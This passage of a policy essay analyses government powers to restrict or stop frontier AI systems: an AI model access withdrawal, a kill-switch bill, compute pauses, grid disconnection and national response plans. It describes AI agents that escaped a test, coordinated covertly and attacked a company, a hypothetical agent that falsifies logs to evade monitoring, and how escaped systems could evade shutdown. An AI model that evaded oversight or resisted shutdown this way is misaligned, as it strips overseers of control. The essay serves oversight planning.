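In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two frontier models without any law written for AI emergencies. Both were versions of the same underlying Anthropic model. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

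On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The department cited national security powers but did not publish the directive, and Perez describes its legal basis as unstated. Perez also cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

Anthropic could not obey the order as written because, the company said, it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). It therefore withdrew both models from everyone, including the Americans whom the directive allowed to keep using them.

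The government's reason was a demonstrated way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, whose method let the public model find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. The government did not disclose a more specific national security finding.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

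The government had begun to loosen the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, regained permission on 30 June to offer the models, and made Fable 5 available worldwide on 1 July.

Whether the directive was justified depends partly on facts the government has not published. Anthropic's point about other models also matters, because if an attacker could get the same help from a competitor's model, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm even if the bypass was dangerous. To block that help, the government would have had to restrict every comparable model, which would have disrupted many more people.

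The withdrawal lasted 19 days. With the invented figures used earlier for an access restriction, the break-even probability is 23% if the government can cancel a false alarm in three days and about 66% if cancelling takes 19 days. The delay may have been reasonable here, because Anthropic needed time to build a fix. But a government that restores access only after a new safeguard is in place has to be much more confident in the original alarm than one that can just reverse its order.

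Under the model clause, the order would have expired after seven days, and the legislature would have had to renew it twice to keep Fable 5 offline until 1 July. A court would have had to rule on a challenge within 72 hours. Both requirements would have forced the government to explain the restriction while it was still in force.

A linked national law would at least avoid the problem with nationality, because a government restricting access in its own territory needs companies to sort users by location. Companies can already do this reasonably well. In 2023, for example, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. Some users can disguise their location, so location blocking works better against widespread ordinary use than against a determined attacker.

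The June episode also shows why countries that buy access to American models might want their own plans. The directive targeted their citizens, and those countries had no part in the decision.

### Legal authority and the ability to stop

The June directive worked quickly because Anthropic could switch off its own service. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined how often governments have the authority to stop an AI system and how often anyone has the technical means.

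The legal survey covered 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure. None of the 40 fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system could run again.

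Perez also studied about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different developers classified them separately, under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical ability to stop the system for physical harms and for agents, which can act on their own.

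The result for agents is a problem for emergency access laws, because a declared international emergency would quite likely involve agents spreading through computer networks. A minister's legal power does little if nobody can carry out the order, and stopping an agent in one place may leave copies or related processes running elsewhere. The power would help more if, for example, a public AI service were producing fraudulent messages on a huge scale and its developer could switch it off but had refused.

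These findings are tentative. Two language models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts. Whether somebody could have stopped a system is also a judgment about something that did not happen, and a short news report may omit who had authority over the system or whether it had a working off switch. The broad contrast between agents and other systems is plausible, but an exact percentage would be a poor basis for a statute.

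Perez recommends a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where it can be stopped. Governments would also need emergency authority over the infrastructure on which agents run, and regulators and independent evaluators would need enforceable access to evidence. A legislature would have to impose the shutdown duty long before any declaration, because companies need time to build a reliable shutdown system.

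People may fail to use a working switch even when they have clear authority to do so. Perez describes a man who was caught at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, and the man died ten days later. Officials with a conditional power could also fail to use it, particularly if each assumed that another agency was responsible. This is another reason to name one official who must decide by a deadline.

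### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would combine the duty to maintain a switch with the authority to order its use. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. By early October, Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI systems, according to Perez.

The bill initially covers a system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million, and its operator offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Companies that only release model weights for download therefore seem to fall outside the definition, although the homeland security secretary could change the definition by rule.

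Covered companies would have to be able to shut a system down, stop its outputs, end all user access, or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. The secretary would also have to consider milder options, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving essential operations to an earlier version. These provisions are useful because, in the June withdrawal, an order about some users led to every user losing access. But disabling one capability might not have helped then, because the bypass defeated the filters meant to recognise dangerous requests.

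The homeland security secretary would decide whether to issue an order, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. This means one of the following:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
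- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill sets a lower threshold for deaths than SB 53, and three of its four categories require no proof of harm. But it does not say how strong the evidence must be. It also requires an incident to have already occurred, so it would probably not have authorised the June directive, which was based on a demonstrated weakness, not an incident.

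The incident must also take place outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, so its drafters probably did not have that attack in mind. Read literally, the exclusion might cover the attack, because the agents were taking an internal test. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents had escaped, but it should not have to win that argument during an emergency. A better exclusion would apply only while a system and its effects remain inside the test environment.

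A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance and report to Congress. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company with just enough revenue to be covered, 25 days of the maximum fine would equal a year of the relevant revenue, though the largest developers could afford it for much longer.

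The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The bill also sets no end date for orders and provides no compensation or procedure for restarting. A mistaken order could last for months unless the secretary withdrew it or a court intervened.

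The bill's reporting duty is weaker than its shutdown power. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, but the government may need to use its emergency power within hours. The bill does expressly name shutdowns and access restrictions, which should help it survive the kind of legal challenge that defeated President Trump's emergency tariffs.

### California's recommendations

Four months later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for a state shutdown power. Four experts had advised on them under a September executive order. The governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a much broader scheme than the federal bill. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also cap the use of AI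 to design its own successors.

For emergencies, the recommendations include wider incident reporting and verified plans for companies to contain or shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown. Independent checks would address part of the technical gap that Perez found, because outside testers could discover before an emergency that a shutdown procedure doesn't work.

The announcement gives this power to "the state" without naming an official and doesn't define an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a power for state officials to stop systems they "deem dangerous". A bill would need to be much more precise about the evidence and how a company could appeal. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that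 the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

This vagueness is common. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. The federal bill specifies the first two fairly well but the third only in part. California has so far chosen the power it wants but left most of the conditions to the legislature.

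### Adding an international finding

The AI Kill Switch Act and the recommendations in California's announcement both leave the judgment to American officials, and neither refers to an international finding. This is understandable, because many of the leading developers are American and American officials can investigate them directly.

An international declaration would add little to the federal shutdown power when the secretary already had evidence of a covered incident. It could be more useful for reporting. The bill would require a company to report only after it becomes aware of an incident involving its own technology, and would not make other developers search their logs. Congress could add a duty to search that takes effect when an international emergency is declared. The American constitution probably makes it advisable to also require a short finding confirming the declaration.

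A state would have more trouble creating such a link. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose information about old European policies, because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. A reporting duty triggered by a foreign body's declaration might meet the same objection, especially if the president had refused to recognise the declaration. California could avoid most of this problem by letting its emergency office request log searches whenever it sees a danger, and treat an international declaration as one piece of evidence of that danger.

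The finding would be more useful to a country that imports its AI services and cannot inspect the models itself. If a declaration named a specific model and service, such a country could treat it like a sanctions listing and let a restriction begin automatically. A national official would be able to lift the restriction immediately.

In most emergencies, the reports should come before the restriction. In July, a government could not have known which company to order to stop the agents until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. On 16 July, it could only have restricted every developer or none. If a log search identified the system within six hours, the minister could restrict only that model.

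The order should identify the model version, functions and territory it covers. It should list services, such as hospitals, that may keep using the model or need time to switch to another. It should also state what would end the restriction. In June, the new filter gave Anthropic and the government something specific to test before the model returned. If an order ended only when officials felt safe, the developer would have no clear task and the officials would have little reason to hurry.

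## Pausing large-scale computing

A compute pause applies to machines rather than to a particular model, so it can stop a system that nobody has identified yet, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It also stops many unrelated systems, and how many depends on what the order forbids.

### Four kinds of pause

Developers use large-scale computing to *train* a model, which can take thousands of chips several weeks. They then adapt the model in *post-training*, for instance to work as an agent. Running the finished model to answer requests is called *inference*. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat restricting training, post-training and inference as separate capacities that a government may need. Banning training, for example, does little about a dangerous model that already exists.

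| Order | Effect on hospitals, banks and other users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No new training runs above a threshold | Almost none during a short pause | Models that already exist keep running |
| No training at all | Small at first, though a bank could not update its fraud detection model | Small training runs are hard to find |
| Named models may not run | Services built on those models fail or need a substitute | Officials must know which models to name |
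| No electricity for a site | Customers lose every service in the building, including those that don't use AI | Backup generators can keep the machines running |

A threshold based on total computing works poorly for a short pause. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. At their combined rate of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a training run would take about 29 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A run started on the first day of a seven-day pause would be only a quarter of the way to the threshold when the pause ended. The order therefore has to count the *planned* size of a run or limit how many chips may work on one job. Inspectors can check the number of chips more easily than a company's plans.

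An order against new training runs also lets existing ones continue, which could be a serious gap because dangerous behaviour can begin during training. OpenAI's agents, for example, first left messages for one another during a training run. Stopping all training would cover such a case, but it would also stop a university laboratory from training small models to read X-rays. A sensible order might stop every run at the developer responsible, if officials know who that is, and only the largest runs elsewhere.

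Stopping named models goes further than the access restrictions discussed earlier, because it also covers the developer's internal use and copies on rented machines. The damage to users could be considerable. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, faster than operators can protect against the risks. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, which could disrupt daily work around the world. A hospital may have no fallback if it has replaced its older software and the staff who knew how to use it.

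Cutting power to a site does the most collateral damage, because a single data centre can serve unrelated customers. Griffin (2026) points out in *Energy and data resilience must be planned together* that payroll, medical records, traffic lights and shop payments all depend on data centres. Griffin runs an energy company and has an interest in stressing the danger, but cites useful survey figures. In 2025, 57% of respondents said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000, and a fifth reported losses above $1 million.

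Moving the affected services elsewhere may also be difficult. Nearly half of American data-centre capacity is in five regional clusters, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Griffin quotes. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so there may be little spare capacity for a hospital's software. But a pause on training would free chips that could run essential services.

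### What has to exist beforehand

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt the development of superhuman AI. They list the technical measures that such a halt might need and grade how ready each one is. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means that implementing the measure would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype.

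Most of the plans the researchers examine rely on some measures graded low. But those plans are for long, mostly global restrictions, while a national emergency pause might last a week. Several of the measures such a pause would need most are graded high, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, setting computing thresholds and imposing controls at the data-centre level. This is fairly encouraging, although the grades are preliminary estimates from 2025 and do not mean that any government has the measures in place.

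The government first needs a register of large computing sites and the chips in them. It could start with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, then send inspectors to count the chips. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to start soon because it will become harder with time. A register of training sites would not be enough, because running a model takes far less computing than training it. An escaped system could run at many smaller sites that the register omits.

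The register also has to list who controls the machines. In a *colocation* data centre, one company provides the building and power while its customers install their own servers. A customer may rent those servers to an AI developer. The developer knows what the servers are running but may be unable to stop a system that has taken over its accounts. The building's owner can still disconnect the servers, though it may not know what they are doing. The government needs a contact at each company who can act at any hour, and it should keep a copy of the contact's phone number outside any system that the emergency might disable.

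The pause also needs a legal order that binds cloud companies and data-centre operators, as well as AI developers. If a cloud company disconnects a customer on a minister's informal request, the customer could sue for breach of contract. The law should protect companies that obey a valid order in good faith and penalise those that refuse.

Checking compliance is easiest if a site has stopped completely, because its power use and network traffic should fall sharply. It is much harder when some work continues, because a data center handling hospital requests may look similar from outside to one post-training a model. Inspectors would need job records and probably access to the machines. Barnett and colleagues caution that companies may find software-based monitoring easier to defeat than other methods.

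Chips could also enforce a pause themselves. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building in a keep-alive signal, so that a chip stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. This would reduce the need to trust the operator. But Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based controls a low readiness grade. An attacker who blocked the signal could also shut down every data centre that relied on it.

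Companies need rules for saving their work and restarting. An order could allow time to save a half-trained model, but if that model is the suspected danger, the delay could also help it escape. The operator should therefore disconnect the machines from outside networks before saving anything.

AI data centres should stop and restart their machines gradually unless the danger is immediate. Rapid swings in their power demand already cause batteries, generators and cooling systems to fail or wear out early, as Carrier Management (2026) reports. A sudden fall in demand also leaves power stations producing too much electricity, so the grid operator needs a warning before a dozen large sites stop work at the same time.

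### Why officials cannot count on cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is the most detailed examination of whether American officials could cut off an AI system's electricity. It concludes that if a system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts, and disconnection from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop".

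Colgan and colleagues place disconnection from the grid at the end of a ladder of six responses:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
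| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies and data-centre operators | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
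| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computing abroad |

The early steps can fail if the developer is unwilling or unable to act, the system has compromised the developer's controls, or people take too long to agree that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues stress that these failures may occur together. A capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown and falsify the data they rely on, so treating each step as an independent safeguard would be a mistake.

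In one hypothetical case, a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

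The case is well chosen because the law matters most in an emergency of this size. If civilisation were plainly at risk, officials might disregard legal obstacles, as Colgan and colleagues acknowledge. But if there were a few hundred victims and the evidence were disputed, a utility's lawyers would want to see a valid order before the utility disconnected a customer.

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes for a power shutdown, including difficulty locating the system, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Even a government with a good register may struggle to locate the system. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing it through its internet address, but think this could be very difficult or effectively impossible if many copies were running on personal computers. It is unclear whether any shutdown is feasible in that case. They list some extreme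 ideas for further research, including turning off parts of the grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

Backup power is a more ordinary obstacle. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Data centres are designed to do this. In July 2026, a power line fault in Ashburn, northern Virginia, led data centres there to switch briefly to backup generators. Demand on the regional grid fell by more than three gigawatts within seconds, the largest such drop in American history, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026). *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) compares this event to one in 2024 that NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, investigated.

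Backup generators can power a data centre for much longer than a brief fault. Edison, in *Virginia Data Center Ran Diesel Generators for 24 Hours*, reports on a site that used its generators for nearly a day. The US Energy Department has relied on this capacity. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that during a heatwave in July 2026 the department told East Coast data centres to use their generators so that residents would have more power for air conditioning. This suited the department because the data centres could leave the grid without stopping work.

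A shutdown order would therefore also have to cover generators, batteries and fuel deliveries. Somebody would have to enter the site and switch off the backup supply, or persuade the operator to do it. But anyone who can do that can usually also disconnect the servers there, without shutting down other people's. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He considers a global cut-off almost impossible.

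Disconnecting several sites from the grid could also spread the damage. Because of the Virginia event, *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) calls for reliability rules on how data centres operate. An official who cut off a whole cluster would deliberately cause a similar drop in demand, and might not stop a single chip.

The rules for the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people far away. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI system could have copied itself elsewhere by then. The white paper covers only American law, so another country would need to check its own. But the conclusion about speed would apply anywhere if a system could move faster than officials could find it and issue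 an order.

### Deciding to stop and carrying it out

Colgan and colleagues say that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to do it. This criticism is partly unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, whose duty to maintain shutdown controls deals with the third step on the ladder reasonably well.

The bill would probably not have helped in the hypothetical case, though. The original developer could not control the adapted agent, and the mid-sized company running it might well have fallen below the bill's revenue threshold. The government would have had to approach the data centre or its network providers, and the bill's shutdown duties are not written for them.

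Other American proposals have a similar gap. An opinion piece published by Rep. Lieu's office describes reports due to a federal department within seven days and a 48-hour deadline for the department to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. These deadlines cover notification and would not shut down any computers. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September 2026, is more promising. As McEachran describes it, the federal standards institute would develop standards and best practices for controlling AI agents, which could include procedures for data-centre operators.

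A law for emergency pauses should give officials direct power over the facility and its network connections, with grid disconnection as a last resort. An operator can disconnect one customer's servers without affecting the rest of the building. The servers can also stay on, which preserves evidence in their memory that a power cut would erase.

### From declaration to verified pause

The timeline below shows how much time a pre-delegated power might save if a country ordered all training to stop at 40 large sites run by a dozen companies, and none refused. It compares a country that already has a register, tested contacts and a standard order with one that has to find the sites and people after the declaration. All the durations are assumptions.

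| Step | Unprepared country | Prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the declaration is genuine and decide to order a pause | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Identify the sites and companies | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Reach someone at each company who can act | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Save work and stop training | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Verify that training has stopped | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| **Total with a pre-delegated power** | **122 hours** | **34 hours** |

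Without a pre-delegated power, parliament must also pass a law. Suppose this takes 48 hours, a day for drafting and a day for the vote, which is about as fast as one could hope for. Officials can look for sites and contacts in the meantime. In the unprepared country that search takes 36 hours, so the law adds only 12 hours to the total. In the prepared country the search takes two hours, so the law adds 46.

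The time until training stops, before anyone has verified it, shows this more clearly:

| | Unprepared country | Prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Without a pre-delegated power | 62 hours | 56 hours |
| With a pre-delegated power | 50 hours | 10 hours |

The power alone saves 12 hours and the preparation alone saves six, but together they save 52. A legislature that grants the power without funding a register and a duty rota gets less than a quarter of that saving.

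If the minister is willing to act, automatic activation would save at most another six hours, because it removes the decision to order a pause but none of the work afterwards. A minister who hesitated for three days would add more time than all the other steps before verification combined, in either country. The case for an automatic pause therefore depends on expecting national officials to be reluctant, since a well-prepared government that wants to act loses little time by deciding for itself.

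Even ten hours could be too slow for agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face, and the timeline begins only after an international body makes its declaration. A pause would be more likely to limit a second wave of damage than to prevent the first.

Verification takes the longest in both countries, and no legal power can shorten it much. In the prepared country, the government would have to trust the companies' own reports for a day after training was supposed to have stopped. Advance inspections help because inspectors can record each site's normal power use and network traffic for later comparison. They could also check the sites with the most chips first.

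If an operator refused to comply, the government might need a court order, which could add days. The law could shorten this delay by requiring a judge to be available at all hours and by stating in advance what evidence is enough for an order. It could also let officials enter a site with technical staff once the judge had approved. Granting these powers in advance would save time only if the government had staff who knew how to disconnect the equipment.

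### Exemptions for essential and defensive uses

A pause could deprive the people trying to contain the emergency of tools they need. Security teams use AI models to search logs and to find and fix software flaws, and they may need more computing during an attack than at any other time. The withdrawal of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 left a selected group of cyber-defenders without that model. Vermeer has also explored the speculative idea of using AI agents to find and stop an escaped AI agent, which would be impossible if the government had stopped all the suitable machines.

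This objection is strong against cutting power to a site or stopping the models that defenders use, but much weaker against stopping new training runs. Defenders need a working model today and would rarely benefit within a week from a training run that had just begun. Some post-training may be an exception, if a developer needs it to repair a dangerous fault. For example, Anthropic had to train a new filter before it could restore Fable 5, and a complete ban on training might have prevented that.

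The usual reply is to exempt essential and defensive uses. Each exemption makes a pause less harmful but harder to verify, because inspectors must distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Barnett and colleagues consider a system in which some verified work continues while other chips are shut off. How much work can continue depends on how well inspectors can make that distinction.

Exemptions could also protect the source of the danger. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, the escaped agent belongs to a company that conducts cyber operations. Such a company could plausibly claim an exemption for cyber defence and, in good faith, support the claim with logs its own agent had falsified. Because exempt machines would be the only ones still running, an escaped system might also seek them out, perhaps by stealing a hospital's credentials.

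Commercial abuse of exemptions is less dramatic but more likely. Almost any large training run could have some medical or security benefit, and a developer that obtained an exemption could gain several weeks on its competitors. A regulator with a few hours to consider hundreds of applications would probably approve too many or favour companies it already knew.

The government can reduce these risks by choosing most exemptions beforehand. It could exempt specific uses, such as hospital triage, emergency calls, payment processing and grid control, and require each operator to register the model version and number of machines it needs. An exempt system would run separately from paused ones and would not be allowed to train or move to other machines. Its operator would send activity records to the regulator, ideally from equipment the system could not alter.

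Defensive uses need a more flexible rule because nobody can predict which tools an attack will require. A named official could approve them for 24 hours at a time, once someone outside the applicant's company has checked that the system was not involved in the incident. The first approval might have to rely on a quick check, but renewals should require more evidence. If the best model for the job is also the suspected source of the incident, defenders should use an older version or a competitor's model instead.

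Some essential services should not get an exemption to keep running a particular model. If a hospital can switch to an older system within an hour, a short delay before the order applies to it protects its patients without leaving a suspect model running for a week. The hospital has to test that switch before an emergency, and the regulator should ask for the results before deciding how long a delay to allow.

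## Response plans agreed in advance

An official with the power to restrict a model or order a compute pause still has to know whom to call, what the order should say, and who signs it if the minister is unavailable. A *playbook* is a response plan, agreed in advance, that sets out who does what, in what order, at each level of severity. In the compute-pause timeline, the legal power saved much more time when the government had also prepared.

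### What a plan adds to a legal power

Much of a playbook is clerical. It names one official, with deputies, for each decision and lists a phone number for someone at every developer who can answer at night. Somebody has to test these numbers regularly because people change jobs. Severity levels match each kind of event to a set of steps, so that officials don't have to argue during a crisis about which response is proportionate. Lawyers draft the orders beforehand and leave blanks for the model, its version and the time limit. Press officers also draft public messages, because a hospital that hears about an access restriction on the radio needs to know whether it may keep its software running. Officials then run exercises to find which of these parts fail.

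The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 is an example of a power used without a shared plan. If officials had reviewed a draft order with Anthropic beforehand, somebody would probably have noticed quickly that the company could not reliably identify foreign nationals. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, leading voices called the decision an own goal that pushed allies away and weakened collective cyber defence. Trust between European and American cyber specialists survived because of years of joint operations and shared intelligence.

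If a plan has no legal power behind it, companies can refuse to follow it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out how they would handle severe risks from their models. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of them never did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. That may have been reasonable, since a company that stops alone can fall behind less careful rivals. But a government that had built its emergency plan around that pause would have needed a new plan.

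### China's national plan

According to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, and the plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster.

The second claim goes too far. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. It mentions AI once, in a long list of things authorities must monitor, along with the weather, epidemics and unusual financial movements. The plan's separate list of emergencies has no AI category. That list is open-ended, and an AI event would most likely count as a network, data or information security incident, all of which the plan classes as accidents. The Party's central cyberspace office would then coordinate the response.

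Accidents, natural disasters and health emergencies each have four grades of severity. Warnings have four colours, from blue up to red, and national responses have four levels. Separate plans for particular hazards set the conditions for each response level.

Some of the general rules would suit an AI emergency. Local authorities must immediately report an event that could develop into one of the two highest grades, even if it does not yet meet the criteria. For improbable but extreme events, officials must raise the response level decisively. Whoever starts a response is responsible for ending it. The first press conference should normally take place within 24 hours.

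The rule on command fits AI less well. The province where a major event happens normally leads the response, which makes sense for a flood. But a company in one province may build an AI system that runs in a data centre in another and does damage in a third. The plan lets the provinces cooperate or a higher authority take over, but the governments involved could lose hours working out which applies.

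### The guide for generative AI services

The more specific Chinese document is an emergency response guide for generative AI services, which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, adopted on 15 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* summarises the guide, which addresses both the companies that provide these services and the authorities that respond to incidents.

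Zhang and colleagues argue that Chinese rules so far mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and they suggest measures that would extend the same approach to catastrophes. The table lists their suggestions beside the guide's four phases. Zhang and colleagues take their own phases from China's Emergency Response Law, whose last phase is recovery and reconstruction.

| Phase of the guide | What the guide recommends | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
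|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | A response team, training, drills, and measures for each type and level of incident | Safety measures tied to dangerous capabilities, and dedicated channels between developers and authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | A monitoring strategy, data analysis and automatic alerts | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and checks by computing providers for AI systems copying themselves |
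| Response | Assess the incident, activate the plan, investigate, restore the service and test it | Suspend or restrict access to critically dangerous models, including inside the company |
| Review and improvement | Regular evaluations and simulations | Investigations that look for failures without assigning blame, and exercises based on past near misses |

The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, such as data leaks and cyberattacks, and four severity grades. The 2024 draft called these grades general, relatively significant, significant and particularly significant, according to MLex's *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (2024). MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the final version bases the grade on the importance of the affected services and data, the business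 losses and the harm to society. Providers should report incidents at "Level 3 and above" immediately. If level 1 is the most severe, as in the national plan, this covers all but the mildest grade.

Grading incidents by damage works for a leak of customer data but could badly underrate an escaped agent. On 4 July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents might have received the lowest grade, because they had caused only an outage on one internal server. The national plan's rule about events that could become serious would work better in such a case.

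The TC260 guide is also not binding, but since 1 November 2025 China has legally required all network operators in the country, including foreign companies, to report cybersecurity incidents. One threshold for reporting is a leak of personal information about more than a million citizens (Morgan Lewis, *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework*, 2025). A chatbot that helped someone make a weapon might not leak data or disrupt a network, so the requirement might not cover some of the events that matter most.

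In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues recount that regulators soon limited its use at government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. An official response team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The episode suggests that Chinese authorities can act fast, but it is weak evidence of how they would stop a system that had escaped from a private developer, because they were giving orders to organisations the state already controls.

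### Proposals in Australia, Canada and the United States

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. The framework assigns each type of hazard a responsible minister, a coordinating department and a plan. It has no AI category, so officials might turn to the cyber plan, under which the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates.

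The Strategist's article argues that using Australia's cyber plan for an AI emergency would bring in the wrong people. Australia defines a cyber incident as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that coaches a user through making a biological weapon affects none of these. The cyber plan would call in people who know how to repair a breached network, but the government would need the developer, AI safety experts and perhaps the operators of the data centres running the model. Many of these people and companies have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers.

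The article proposes a dedicated AI crisis plan. The plan would list options, such as restricting access, returning a service to an earlier version or isolating affected systems, and specify who can authorise each one. Officials would practise it through the national exercise programme and involve contacts abroad, because many of the relevant companies and machines are overseas. The government should also review its critical infrastructure law to make sure it covers providers of high-end AI computing.

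The objection to cyber plans is convincing for biological weapons but weaker for escaped agents. The July attack on Hugging Face was a security breach, so cyber specialists were the right people to call first. A sensible plan would have them begin the response and add AI experts as soon as anyone suspected an autonomous system. As of February 2026, Australia had adopted the general commitment but not the dedicated plan.

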